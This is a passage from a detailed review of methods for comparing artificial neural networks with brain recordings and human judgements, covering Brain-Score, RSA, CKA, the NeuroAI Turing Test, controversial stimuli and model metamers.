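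Accuracy itself may not be the cause. Linsley and colleagues used about 200,000 ImageNet pictures in which people had marked the parts they found useful for recognising the object. They trained six networks with an added penalty that grew as the parts that most affected the network's answer diverged from the parts people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the other 135 networks did. Because the experimenters changed the training deliberately, this is better evidence about causes than a trend across existing networks. The result suggests that the usual training leads networks to use features that IT does not, and that training on human behaviour can correct this.

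Very different networks can also score almost the same. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2024 study in which Colin Conwell and colleagues found similar scores for vastly different architectures. The variety of the pictures a network had trained on made the most consistent difference to its score. Höfling and colleagues also found similar scores for very different networks when they tested 47 of them against fMRI scans of ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels, scored highest. VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, and two versions of CLIP were also among the best, despite different training data, goals and architectures. In most brain regions, several networks had average scores within the 95% confidence interval of the top network's score.

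One explanation is that the networks share the part of their representations that matters for the score. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs and training. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. Networks could therefore differ in all their other dimensions and still get similar scores.

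Soni and colleagues (2024) and *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) both found that rankings also change with the measure. A simulation in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) shows how measures can disagree. A simulated brain represents five properties of an object: its two coordinates, size, rotation and colour. One model represents only the coordinates, another only the other three properties, and a third all five. Predicting the brain's activity from each model gives correlations of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.95. Canonical correlation, which finds the best-matching direction in the two systems, gives 0.99 for all three, because one shared direction is enough for a high score. Neither measure is wrong, but they define similarity differently, so a researcher who reports only one has chosen a definition.

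### The dispute over what prediction proves

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that a network may predict brain recordings well from features that the brain does not use. They therefore want researchers to test whether a network works like the brain with controlled experiments that vary particular features.

This is the mimic effect that Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated for RSA, and fitted weights make it easier to produce. Testing on held-out pictures does not prevent it. If shape and texture correlate at 0.8 in natural photographs, a mapping fitted from texture alone will achieve a correlation of 0.8 when predicting a neuron that responds only to shape, in new photographs as well as those used for fitting.

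Results with unusual pictures support the worry. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 networks with fMRI responses using RSA. Some networks fully captured how early visual areas represent real objects, but the networks did not fully capture how the brain represents artificial objects at any level of visual processing, even though the brain processes both kinds with the same circuits. The maps of Linsley and colleagues also support the worry. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues that go with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

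Feather and colleagues reply to a later version of the criticism, in which Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers (2024) claimed that networks' predictions of IT depend disproportionately on how they process backgrounds. Feather and colleagues point out that neurons in IT carry information about much more than an object's category, including the background. A network that predicts their activity from the background may therefore be capturing something the brain does. Aran Nayebi, one of Feather's co-authors, also worked on CORnet-S with the makers of Brain-Score.

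This is a good answer if the network and the neurons respond to the same things in the background. In Linsley and colleagues' recordings they apparently did not, but those recordings used only 28 pictures and came from regions selected for their response to faces, so they don't settle the question for IT as a whole. The answer also doesn't resolve the general objection, because a network can predict a neuron's activity from a feature that the neuron doesn't respond to.

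Feather and colleagues also see controlled experiments as compatible with benchmarks. Any experiment that researchers can run on both models and animals can become a benchmark test. Similarly, falsification is one of Brain-Score's stated purposes, and Brain-Score (2024) offered prizes for experiments on which the leading models failed.

Including such experiments helps only if their results substantially affect how models are judged. On a leaderboard that averages 50 benchmarks, a model that scores 0.5 on all the others loses just 0.01 by scoring 0 on a controlled experiment. Someone choosing a general-purpose predictor of neurons might reasonably ignore that loss. But the failed experiment could be decisive against the claim that the model shares the brain's mechanism, and Bowers and colleagues seem to be right about this. The assumption behind the 2018 benchmark needs separate evidence,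 which a high average does not provide.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A corrected score of 0.6 is hard to judge without knowing how well one brain predicts another. Feather and colleagues propose making that comparison the standard in a NeuroAI Turing Test. Their test keeps Alan Turing's requirement that a machine behave indistinguishably from a person, and adds that a model's internal activity must be as close to a brain's as brains are to one another.

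Researchers choose a measure, such as linear prediction or RSA. They apply it to every pair of animals or people, then to the model paired with each of them, and test whether the two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically further from the brains than the brains are from one another. A model can pass with one measure and fail with another.

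How well another brain predicts the recordings is usually a lower standard than the one set by noise alone. Suppose that after correction for noise a perfect model would score 1, another monkey's brain scores 0.60, and a network scores 0.54. The network is far from 1 but reaches 90% of the other brain's score. According to Feather and colleagues, the best networks are at about this level for IT in macaques, on the recordings behind the 2019 Brain-Score, and for human fMRI responses to natural pictures. Networks also reach nearly 90% in the visual cortex of mice. They fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, and RSA shows a clear gap for human responses to sound. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones.

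Predicting a brain's responses as well as a second brain does is less impressive than it sounds when few animals took part. With two monkeys, there are two brain-to-brain scores, since each can predict the other, and two scores for the model. A rank test on two sets of two cannot give a p-value below 1 in 6, so it would never find a significant difference, and the conclusion would depend entirely on comparing the averages. The second monkey is also at a disadvantage because its predictions use only the neurons that the electrodes recorded, often a few hundred at most, while the model's predictions use every unit in a layer.

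The results of Höfling and colleagues illustrate the second problem with human data. With linear prediction, their best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's activity did, on average, in almost every region. It would be odd to conclude that the networks resemble a person's brain more closely than another person's brain does. Noise in the individual scans may be part of the explanation, since the human reference was substantially higher when they predicted each person from the average of the other nine. RSA on the same data showed no sign that networks had reached the human level.

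### Patterns across brain regions

Because so many networks passed or nearly passed, Höfling and colleagues added a requirement. The first visual area, V1, resembles some regions more than others. A network layer that works like V1 should therefore match V1 well, its close relatives somewhat less, and distant regions least. The researchers call this profile an alignment pattern. The example below uses invented scores for four regions.

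| Region in another person's brain | One person's V1 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| V4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MT | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Networks A and B both score 0.8 for V1, so they would tie in a ranking based on V1. But the correlation with the brain's pattern is 0.99 for network A and 0 for network B, which matches the motion area MT as well as it matches V1. Network B may be a useful general-purpose predictor, but it is not a good model of V1 in particular.

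Höfling and colleagues computed these patterns for 19 visual regions, mainly with RSA. The patterns were consistent across people and differed between regions. For six regions, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections in scans of 1,065 other people, which suggests that they reflect something about how the visual system is organised.

No network matched the brain's patterns as well as people matched one another. The highest-scoring networks often did not have the most brain-like patterns. V-JEPA 2, for example, had top scores but low pattern similarity in most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be statistically tied with the best network on both score and pattern similarity, few qualified in most regions.

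A correlation between patterns ignores their overall level. A network that matched every region half as well as a brain does would get a perfect pattern score, so the requirement only makes sense alongside the ordinary one. The comparison also still uses only one set of videos. The requirement does let a network fail for predicting too much, which a ranking by average score would reward.

### Prediction scores for language models

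Similar questions arise when researchers use language models to predict brain activity. Speech and brain activity both change gradually over time, so a signal that contains no linguistic information can predict a recording slightly better than chance. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests six small models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, against such signals. It uses recordings from three datasets, each with 9 to 11 participants.

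A model first had to predict the recordings better than a simple baseline, and then better than the best of several controls, such as random features with the same gradual drift, or the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer lined up with the words. In 218 of 414 comparisons the model did not beat the baseline, and in the other 196 it beat the baseline but not the best control. Jia also tested the patterns across brain sites, the effect of removing linguistic information from the model, and how close the model came to the brain-to-brain level. None of the 146 cases in the final table passed any of the four tests.

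Jia also ran the method on data that should pass, to check that it didn't reject everything. An artificial signal passed all four tests. In one dataset, brain recordings from one session passed the pattern test against recordings from another session, but in a second dataset, recordings from different people did not pass it.

Even so, the study is weaker evidence about good prediction scores than its title implies. The models' raw correlation with the recordings was positive in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. So in at least 161 of the 196 cases where a model beat the baseline, its correlation was zero or less and the baseline's was even lower. Jia has shown that a lax criterion would have counted many of these as successes. It remains unclear whether a model that predicts the brain well would pass the stricter tests. Jia makes no claim about larger models, and acknowledges that strict controls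 may remove some genuine effects of language.

### Transformations between objects

Kamitani tests whether brains and networks respond similarly to changes between images. Going from a photograph of a chair to one of a dog changes the activity in a person's brain and in a network. If the two respond similarly, a fitted linear map should convert the change in the brain into the change in the network. Kamitani measures the mismatch in both directions and divides it by the mismatch after shuffling the pairs of photographs. A score of 0 means the changes correspond perfectly, and a score of 1 is meant to represent chance.

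To study one kind of change at a time, such as from inanimate to animate, Kamitani uses a third network to describe how two photographs differ. Linear maps then estimate how a difference along that dimension changes activity in the brain and in the network under test. In the simulation with five properties, this method showed differences between the models that the standard measures had missed. The model that represented only position scored 0.02 for changes in position and about 0.57 for changes in size, rotation and colour. The model that represented the other three properties showed the reverse pattern.

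Kamitani compared three vision networks with fMRI recordings of five people looking at photographs. Of six dimensions, animacy had the best average score at 0.39, where lower is better. Texture was next at 0.52, and the real-world size of the object was worst at 0.72. Simple visual properties such as brightness corresponded best between early brain areas and early network layers, while animacy and size corresponded best between later areas and later layers.

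The ordering of brain areas and layers held up in the four participants whom Kamitani had set aside to confirm it. Animacy's lead is less secure, because the averages combine three describing networks, and some of these could not detect the visual dimensions at all, which raised the scores for those dimensions. Only DreamSim, a network trained to reflect human judgements of similarity, could describe all six dimensions. With DreamSim alone, animacy and texture score almost the same, at 0.37 and 0.40.

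The chance level is also doubtful, because a model with none of the five properties still scored about 0.58 in the simulation. The real data may behave differently, but the score of 0.72 for size is not clear evidence that brains and networks share that transformation. The study is most useful for raising the question of whether they share such transformations. Two systems could agree closely on a set of photographs and still respond differently when an object becomes larger or animate, and a single prediction score would not show which changes they handle differently.

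### What held-out prediction establishes

When a network predicts a neuron's responses to held-out pictures, the fitted mapping has generalised to more pictures of the same kind, so its weights have not merely memorised the training pictures. This is only weak evidence of how well it would predict responses to out-of-distribution pictures. Models' scores on two sets of pictures had a correlation of 0.57, which suggests that even the ranking of models can change with the pictures used.

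Accurate prediction also doesn't show how a model produces its predictions. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a leading model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings to predict neural responses to videos. Its early layers contained a large group of units that stayed active whatever the stimulus, which has no counterpart in the retina. Its last stages fitted the recordings using many specialised features that varied less than real cells of one type do. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin". The mismatch with the retina is not surprising in itself, because the early layers need not correspond to it. But the model's output, which was trained to match the recordings, also contained more brief bursts of response than real neurons in the visual cortex produce.

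Neural predictivity also does not imply that the model behaves like the animal, even on the pictures in the test. Researchers predict the neurons' responses by fitting weights to the network's internal activity, whereas the network's answers depend on its own final layer. Suppose someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" in the output of a network that predicts IT well. Its internal activity is unchanged, so it predicts IT exactly as before, but it now calls every cat it recognises a dog. The 2019 behavioural score would not reveal the swap either, because it used a newly trained classifier in place of the network's own output.

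## Simulated networks whose true similarity is known

Nobody can check a similarity score of 0.6 between a network and a brain, because the true similarity is unknown. Researchers therefore test similarity measures on artificial networks they have built themselves. If they know that two networks compute the same thing, or have the same architecture, they can see whether the score reflects it.

### The same outputs from different representations

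In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse a network simple enough to solve on paper. Its first set of weights, W₁, turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and its second set, W₂, turns that activity into an output y = W₂h. The network's decision rule is therefore y = W₂W₁x.

Now take any matrix G that has an inverse, and replace W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹. The output becomes

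(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is the same as before for every x. But the hidden activity has changed from h to Gh.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, W₁ is the identity matrix, and W₂ adds the two numbers. The hidden activity then equals the input. Let G be diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first hidden unit's activity by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The new readout divides the first unit's activity by 10 before adding.

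| Input | Hidden activity, original | Hidden activity, rescaled | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Q = (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (30, 0) | 3 |
| R = (2, 5) | (2, 5) | (20, 5) | 7 |

In the original network, P and Q are the closest pair (3.2 apart), followed by P and R (4.5) and then Q and R (5.1). In the rescaled network the same distances are 30.0, 20.4 and 11.2, so the order is reversed. RSA with a rank correlation therefore gives the two networks −1, the lowest possible score, even though they agree on every input. Neural predictivity would do better, because a fitted linear mapping can undo G.

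It is just as easy to produce the opposite mistake, where networks with different outputs get a perfect similarity score. Suppose a second network has the same hidden layer as the original, but its readout subtracts the layer's second number from its first. For P, Q and R, the original network outputs 1, 3 and 7, and the second outputs −1, 3 and −3. RSA, CKA and neural predictivity all give a perfect score because the hidden layers are identical.

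This is consistent with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, because "functional" there refers to what a decoder could extract from a representation. A decoder could extract the sum from either network's hidden layer, even though only one of the networks outputs it.

Besides being rescaled, a hidden layer can carry information that the readout ignores or cancels out. Braun and colleagues used this to choose weights for a small network that places items in a hierarchy. The outputs stayed correct, but the hidden activity for the items formed an elephant when plotted. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they arranged the activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label of any training image. The network's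 labels for other images may have changed, so they also tried alterations that preserve the output for every input, such as adding hidden units that the next layer ignores. These too could remove the structure of the task from the similarity table.

They then let the weights of linear networks drift at random among solutions to a task. For the more flexible kinds of solution, RSA scores between two networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Linear predictivity was slightly higher between networks with the same function, but it depended mainly on which kinds of solution were being compared.

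### Networks that tolerate noise in their weights

Much of this freedom disappears if a network has to withstand small random errors in its own weights. An error in a readout weight does more damage when the hidden activity is large, and an error in a first-layer weight does more damage when the readout weights are large. Braun and colleagues show that, for suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

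‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

the sum of the squares of all the hidden activities for the training inputs, plus the sum of the squares of the readout weights. In the example with P, Q and R, this is 39 + 2, or 41, for the original network and about 1,327 for the rescaled one. The lowest possible total is about 15. It belongs to networks whose hidden layer stores only the sum of the two inputs, since that is all the output needs. The distances between P and Q, P and R, and Q and R are then always in the ratio 2 : 6 : 4, however the hidden units share the work. RSA between any two such networks gives 1.

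In general, the training data completely determine the similarity table of the networks that best withstand noise in their weights. The data also completely determine the table of the networks with the smallest possible weights, but the two tables can differ. RSA can therefore score a network of one kind as less than perfectly similar to a network of the other, even when both compute the same function.

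Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data has this effect, because both depend only on a network's outputs, and networks related by G give the same outputs for every input. Braun and colleagues conclude that in two-layer linear networks, hidden activity on the training inputs gives no information about performance on a second dataset.

They suggest that brains and artificial networks may have similar representations because both benefit from tolerating noise in their connections. In artificial networks, training methods that favour small weights could have this effect. But they call it an inductive bias rather than a general principle, and warn against assuming without specific justification that similar representations and similar functions go together.

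### Known networks in place of the brain

The derivation shows that the measures can go wrong, but not how often they do with networks that people use. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this by using the activity of a known network in place of brain recordings. Six networks each served as the "brain" in turn, including AlexNet, ResNet18, the recurrent CORnet-S and a vision transformer, which relies on attention instead of convolution. The candidates had the same six architectures, but in all cases except one they started training from different random values.

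Conditions were much more favourable than in real experiments. The activity had no noise, the right architecture was always among the candidates, and the experimenters sampled 3,000 units in each layer, far more than electrodes usually record.

With linear regression, the right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18 matched CORnet-S best, so a researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections. With CKA, the right architecture always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly. The margin was larger when the experimenters used every unit.

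A neuroscientist is unlikely to have a candidate model with exactly the brain's architecture, and may only want to know whether the brain does something like convolution or something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets, leaving out the target's own architecture. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly on 15 of the target layers with CKA, and on 10 with regression. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks from the two groups overlapped on almost all layers, so a researcher who tested only one network of each kind could easily have picked the wrong kind.

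Photographs and synthetic objects distinguished correct from incorrect architectures better than the texture and noise images that Brain-Score used for early visual areas. This comparison isn't quite fair, because there were only 135 texture and noise images but at least 3,000 images of each of the other types.

These failures are a reason not to infer the brain's wiring from a high score. They matter less for testing whether a model behaves like people, since networks with different architectures can have similar decision rules, and all the networks here had learned from the same set of photographs. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports more favourable results. RSA, CKA and a measure that matches individual units were the most reliable at recovering known model families and cortical regions.

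### Adding human noise

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, made the test more realistic by simulating the odd-one-out choices that people make about the THINGS photographs. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models to best predict the human choices. They then adjusted the randomness of each model's answers to match that of people, who agree with the majority on a given triplet about 68% of the time.

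Avitan and Golan then used each model in turn to simulate a set of participants' choices. They fitted all 20 models to each simulated set from scratch and checked which predicted new choices best. If the method works, the best predictor should be the model that generated the choices.

With a few thousand choices, the model that had produced the data scored highest less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. With 100,000 choices, it scored highest less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, nearly as many as in the whole human dataset, the figure was below 80%. The errors were systematic, since one CLIP model often scored highest on data that it had not produced. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

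The fitted transformation seems largely responsible. When it had to change a model a lot to match people, other models could predict that model's choices relatively well. Restricting the transformation made it easier to identify the right model, but all the models then predicted people's actual choices less well. A flexible mapping can undo harmless differences such as G, but can also hide differences that matter.

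Avitan and Golan tested only behaviour, and note that the problem could be more or less severe for brain recordings. The percentages depend on which models are compared. In a real experiment the true model, a person's own representation, is never among the candidates, so passing this test is a minimum requirement.

### Data made to score well

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to increase their similarity score with recordings from monkeys. As they did this, they checked whether a decoder could extract from the numbers the information that the monkeys needed for their task.

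In one of the five sets of recordings, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to judge either their colour or their motion. A decoder could identify from the recorded neurons which one a monkey was meant to judge. It did worse on the artificial data, even after optimisation had brought their CKA with the recordings close to 1. The same happened when the similarity measure being optimised was ordinary linear regression, or some versions of it that used held-out data and penalised large weights.

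The reason is that some measures depend mostly on whatever varies most. Statisticians can split a recording into components, each with its own share of the variance. Suppose that one component is replaced by noise of the same size. If λₖ is the variance of that component, CKA between the altered recording and the original is approximately

1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ².

Suppose a recording has two components, one accounting for 90% of the variance and the other for 10%. Replacing the smaller one with noise lowers CKA only to about 0.99 (1 − 0.01/0.82). Angular Procrustes, a version of Procrustes distance rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, falls to about 0.71. CKA therefore stays close to 1 even if the lost component encodes what the monkey has to judge.

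In the optimised data too, angular Procrustes captured small components much earlier than CKA did. In the recordings where Cloos and colleagues compared the two, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse. They found no single threshold for a good score across datasets. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one set of recordings, while another set needed more than 0.8.

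These experiments use optimised noise, which nobody would propose as a model of the brain, so they show what can be missing despite a high score but not what a typical high-scoring network lacks. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the method of optimisation may also affect which components appear first. But the formula for CKA doesn't depend on the optimisation, and it also applies to trained networks.

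### Simple features dominate

Trained networks tend to represent some of the things they compute much more strongly than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to answer two unrelated questions about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether a particular digit was a one, and the hard one was whether four other digits included an odd number of ones. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new strings, and both answers were equally important to its output.

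The follow-up, *Representation Biases*, reports that in the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the answer to the hard one for only about 5%. The network still used its weak representation of the hard answer. When the experimenters shifted the activity along the direction that encoded the hard answer, the network's answer to the hard question flipped and its answer to the easy one did not.

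An example with four strings, one for each combination of answers, shows how this affects RSA. One network represents the easy answer with ten times the variance of the hard one. Its table of distances correlates at 1.00 (to two decimal places) with that of a network that represents only the easy answer, and at −0.45 with that of a network that represents only the hard one. Both correlations would be 0.50 if the first network represented the two answers equally strongly.

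In the experiments, networks trained on both questions were, by RSA, very similar to networks trained on the easy question alone and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. RSA also underestimated the similarity of networks that compute the same hard features, and using a different distance measure made little difference.

Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first end up with more of the variance. Networks can also represent a hard feature in more ways, which produce different patterns of activity. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two digits is a 1 by checking that at least one is and that not both are, or by checking for each of the two possible cases. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and counted every pattern relevant to it, the imbalance disappeared.

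How strongly a network represents a feature depends on more than the feature's simplicity. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. Transformers that gave several answers in sequence tended to represent the earlier ones more strongly. The bias towards easy features can also reverse. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour first. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias simply by giving more weight to complex features.

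The bias also makes the human ceiling harder to interpret. If two people compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways, neither person's brain activity will predict that part of the other's, and the ceiling will be lower, as if the shortfall were noise. *Representation Biases* points out that a model could then reach the ceiling by matching the easy features alone. It is not known whether brains favour simple features as these networks do, since brains learn by different rules and have to save energy.

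### Whether training narrows the possibilities

Defenders of representational measures can reply that elephants and optimised noise are irrelevant, because nobody trains networks to produce them. If learning and noise limit trained networks and brains to a small subset of the possible solutions, similar representations could be good evidence of similar function.

One argument for this comes from the philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who suggested in 2024 that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that solve them are more likely to resemble one another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea into theorems about minimal networks and concludes that, for common types of unit, a linear mapping connects any two minimal networks that solve a sufficiently hard task. This supports the use of neural predictivity, which fits such a mapping. It gives less support to RSA, because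 G is also a linear mapping and it reversed the order of the distances.

A stronger result concerns stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain a proof that this method leads certain deep linear networks to the same representation, apart from a rotation, even if their sizes and training data differ. Most of the best solutions lack this property, so the training method is responsible for the match. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, also reports near-perfect matches between all the layers of two six-layer networks trained separately on altered pictures of digits. RSA based on straight-line distances ignores rotations, so it would work well in these cases. But the proof points to at least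 six ways the match can fail.

Some other trained networks do not converge like this. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023), networks with small output weights solved a task with very similar activity, apart from rotations, while those with large output weights solved it in visibly different ways. How much they differed varied considerably between tasks. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same objective also reached structurally distinct solutions to one task.

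The evidence from brains is indirect. Braun and colleagues cite studies in several species in which the neural response to a stimulus drifts over time, although perception and behaviour seem stable. This suggests that a brain can move between solutions. If most of the drift is rotation, however, it would not affect RSA.

The reply therefore answers the elephants, which the experimenters had to construct, but not the results on easy and hard features, because those networks were trained in the ordinary way and RSA still mismeasured their similarity. Even when representations converge, *Representation Biases* suggests that the systems may agree mainly on easy features, and a high score would not show whether they also agree on the hard ones.

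Even the networks most robust to noise in their weights can have the same representation but behave differently. For example, the most robust network that outputs the sum of two inputs has the same similarity table as the most robust network that outputs the negative of the sum.

Networks with identical similarity tables can also respond differently to new inputs. Suppose the network with inputs P, Q and R had a third input unit that was zero throughout training. The weights from that unit would affect neither the hidden activity during training nor the readout weights, so they could take any value without making the network less robust to noise in its weights. Two maximally robust networks could then have identical similarity tables for the training inputs but respond differently once the third unit became active. If the networks also had to withstand noise in their inputs, the best solution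 would be for the third unit to have no effect on their outputs. Both networks would then generalise in the same way, but people might well take the third input into account.

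## Images and sentences built to make models and people disagree

Most of the tests so far use inputs that experimenters chose without regard to where the models differ. With good models, this wastes most of the data. If two classifiers each label 99% of ordinary pictures correctly, they can give different labels to at most 2% of them, so at least 98% of the pictures cannot show which classifier is more like a person. An experimenter can instead find inputs that the two models label differently and ask people only about those. Each person's answer will then differ from that of at least one model.

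### Controversial images

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, call an image controversial if two models give it clearly different labels. Suppose they want an image that model A labels 7 and model B labels 3. They start from random noise and give the image a score,

min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)},

where A(7) is the probability that A assigns to a 7 being present, and so on. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if all of them are. If A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.2 to the 3, and B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.1 to the 7, the score is 0.8. A computer changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the score, and an image counts as controversial if it reaches 0.75.

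Nobody has to know the right label in advance. This is an advantage over adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to change a network's answer. Their makers usually have to assume the alteration is too small to change what people see.

The first experiment compared all 36 pairs of nine models that classify handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 20 controversial images for each pair, plus 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could give high ratings to several digits or to none. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people.

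Images built to make two ordinary classifiers disagree mostly looked meaningless to people, which counted against both classifiers. One of these classifiers still detected digits in the meaningless images, even though it had also been trained on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs as examples of non-digits. The best model was Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit most likely to have produced the picture. When the images were built to make ABS and an ordinary classifier disagree, people almost always recognised the digit that ABS had detected.

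The second experiment used seven models that sort small photographs into ten categories. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. The best model, JEM-20, had learned both to label pictures and to estimate how probable a picture is. A network with the same architecture that had learned only to label did significantly worse. This is better evidence for generative training than Imagen's high κ, because the architecture is held constant. But JEM-20 also refines its representation of each picture in 20 steps before answering, and the other network does not, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

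In both experiments, the average of the other participants predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. The models that did best on the images built to cause disagreement also did not do best on ordinary images. ABS predicted people's responses to ordinary digits worse than the standard classifiers did, and a network first trained on ImageNet did best on ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues point out that a model that worked as people do should have done best on both kinds of image.

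### Controversial sentences

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, did the same with language. They showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which they would be more likely to come across. The nine language models ranged from a table of how often pairs of words occur together to GPT-2, and all of them are very weak by current standards.

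On random pairs of sentences from Reddit comments, the models usually rated the same sentence as more probable, and their accuracy at predicting people's choices did not differ significantly. Even the table of word pairs did quite well. The experimenters then searched the comments for pairs on which two models disagreed. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" (Roche is a character in a video game). GPT-2 rated the second sentence about 100 million times as probable as the first, while a model called ELECTRA rated the first as much more probable. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

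These pairs separated the models. GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's responses best, and the table of word pairs predicted them worst. Six of the nine models fell significantly below the human ceiling.

To separate the models further, the experimenters rewrote sentences one word at a time. They started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and lowered the probability GPT-2 gave the sentence without lowering ELECTRA's, which produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Lowering ELECTRA's probability without lowering GPT-2's produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". On pairs of rewritten sentences, GPT-2 was the only model not significantly below the ceiling, and the three weakest models did much worse than guessing.

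However, these scores depend on which models are compared. When two models disagree about which of two sentences is more likely, exactly one of them matches each participant's choice, so their accuracies on such pairs add up to 100%. GPT-2's high score is therefore partly due to comparison with models that predict people's choices poorly.

The models did worse when Golan and colleagues paired each natural sentence with a rewritten version to which a given model assigned at least as high a probability. If the model's probabilities matched people's judgements, people should have chosen the rewritten version at least half the time. They preferred the natural sentence, and every model, including GPT-2, predicted their choices worse than chance. Golan and colleagues contrast this with a report that GPT-2 accounts for nearly all the explainable variation in brain responses to natural sentences.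 They think the mapping fitted between the model and the brain responses may explain part of the discrepancy.

The nine models differed in architecture, training data and training task, so the experiment could not show why some did better. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing six networks that share an architecture but were trained on different tasks. The 864 participants judged how different two faces looked, using both random and controversial pairs. The networks that matched people most robustly had learned to identify faces, classify objects, or recover the underlying scene from a picture.

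### Model metamers

Controversial inputs cannot expose a mistake that all the competing models share. Researchers can test one model without a rival by using metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system processes as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the activity in one layer of a network for a natural picture, such as a photo of a dog. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activity in that layer. Later layers receive only this layer's output, so their activity matches too, and the network labels the new image "dog". If the network discards only the information that people discard when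 they recognise objects, people should also see a dog.

The experimenters tested ten standard image networks by asking people to sort each network's metamers into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original images. Recognition then fell from layer to layer and ended close to chance, about 6%. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise, and people's answers to them followed no reliable pattern. Two speech networks gave a similar result with recorded words.

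Such a network treats a dog and a patch of apparent noise as equivalent, so it ignores distinctions that people rely on. Adversarial examples show the opposite fault, where a network responds to differences that people cannot see. Fixing one fault does not necessarily fix the other. Networks trained on adversarial examples had more recognisable metamers, though those from the late layers were still not fully recognisable. But among 25 such networks, the ones that best resisted adversarial changes did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

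Other tests were also poor predictors of how recognisable a network's metamers were. Five of the ten networks had ranked between 1st and 59th on Brain-Score's neural benchmarks, and across a larger set of models those benchmarks were only weakly related to recognisability. Accuracy on model-vs-human's distorted pictures had no significant correlation with it (−0.17). Training networks on stylised pictures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers more recognisable.

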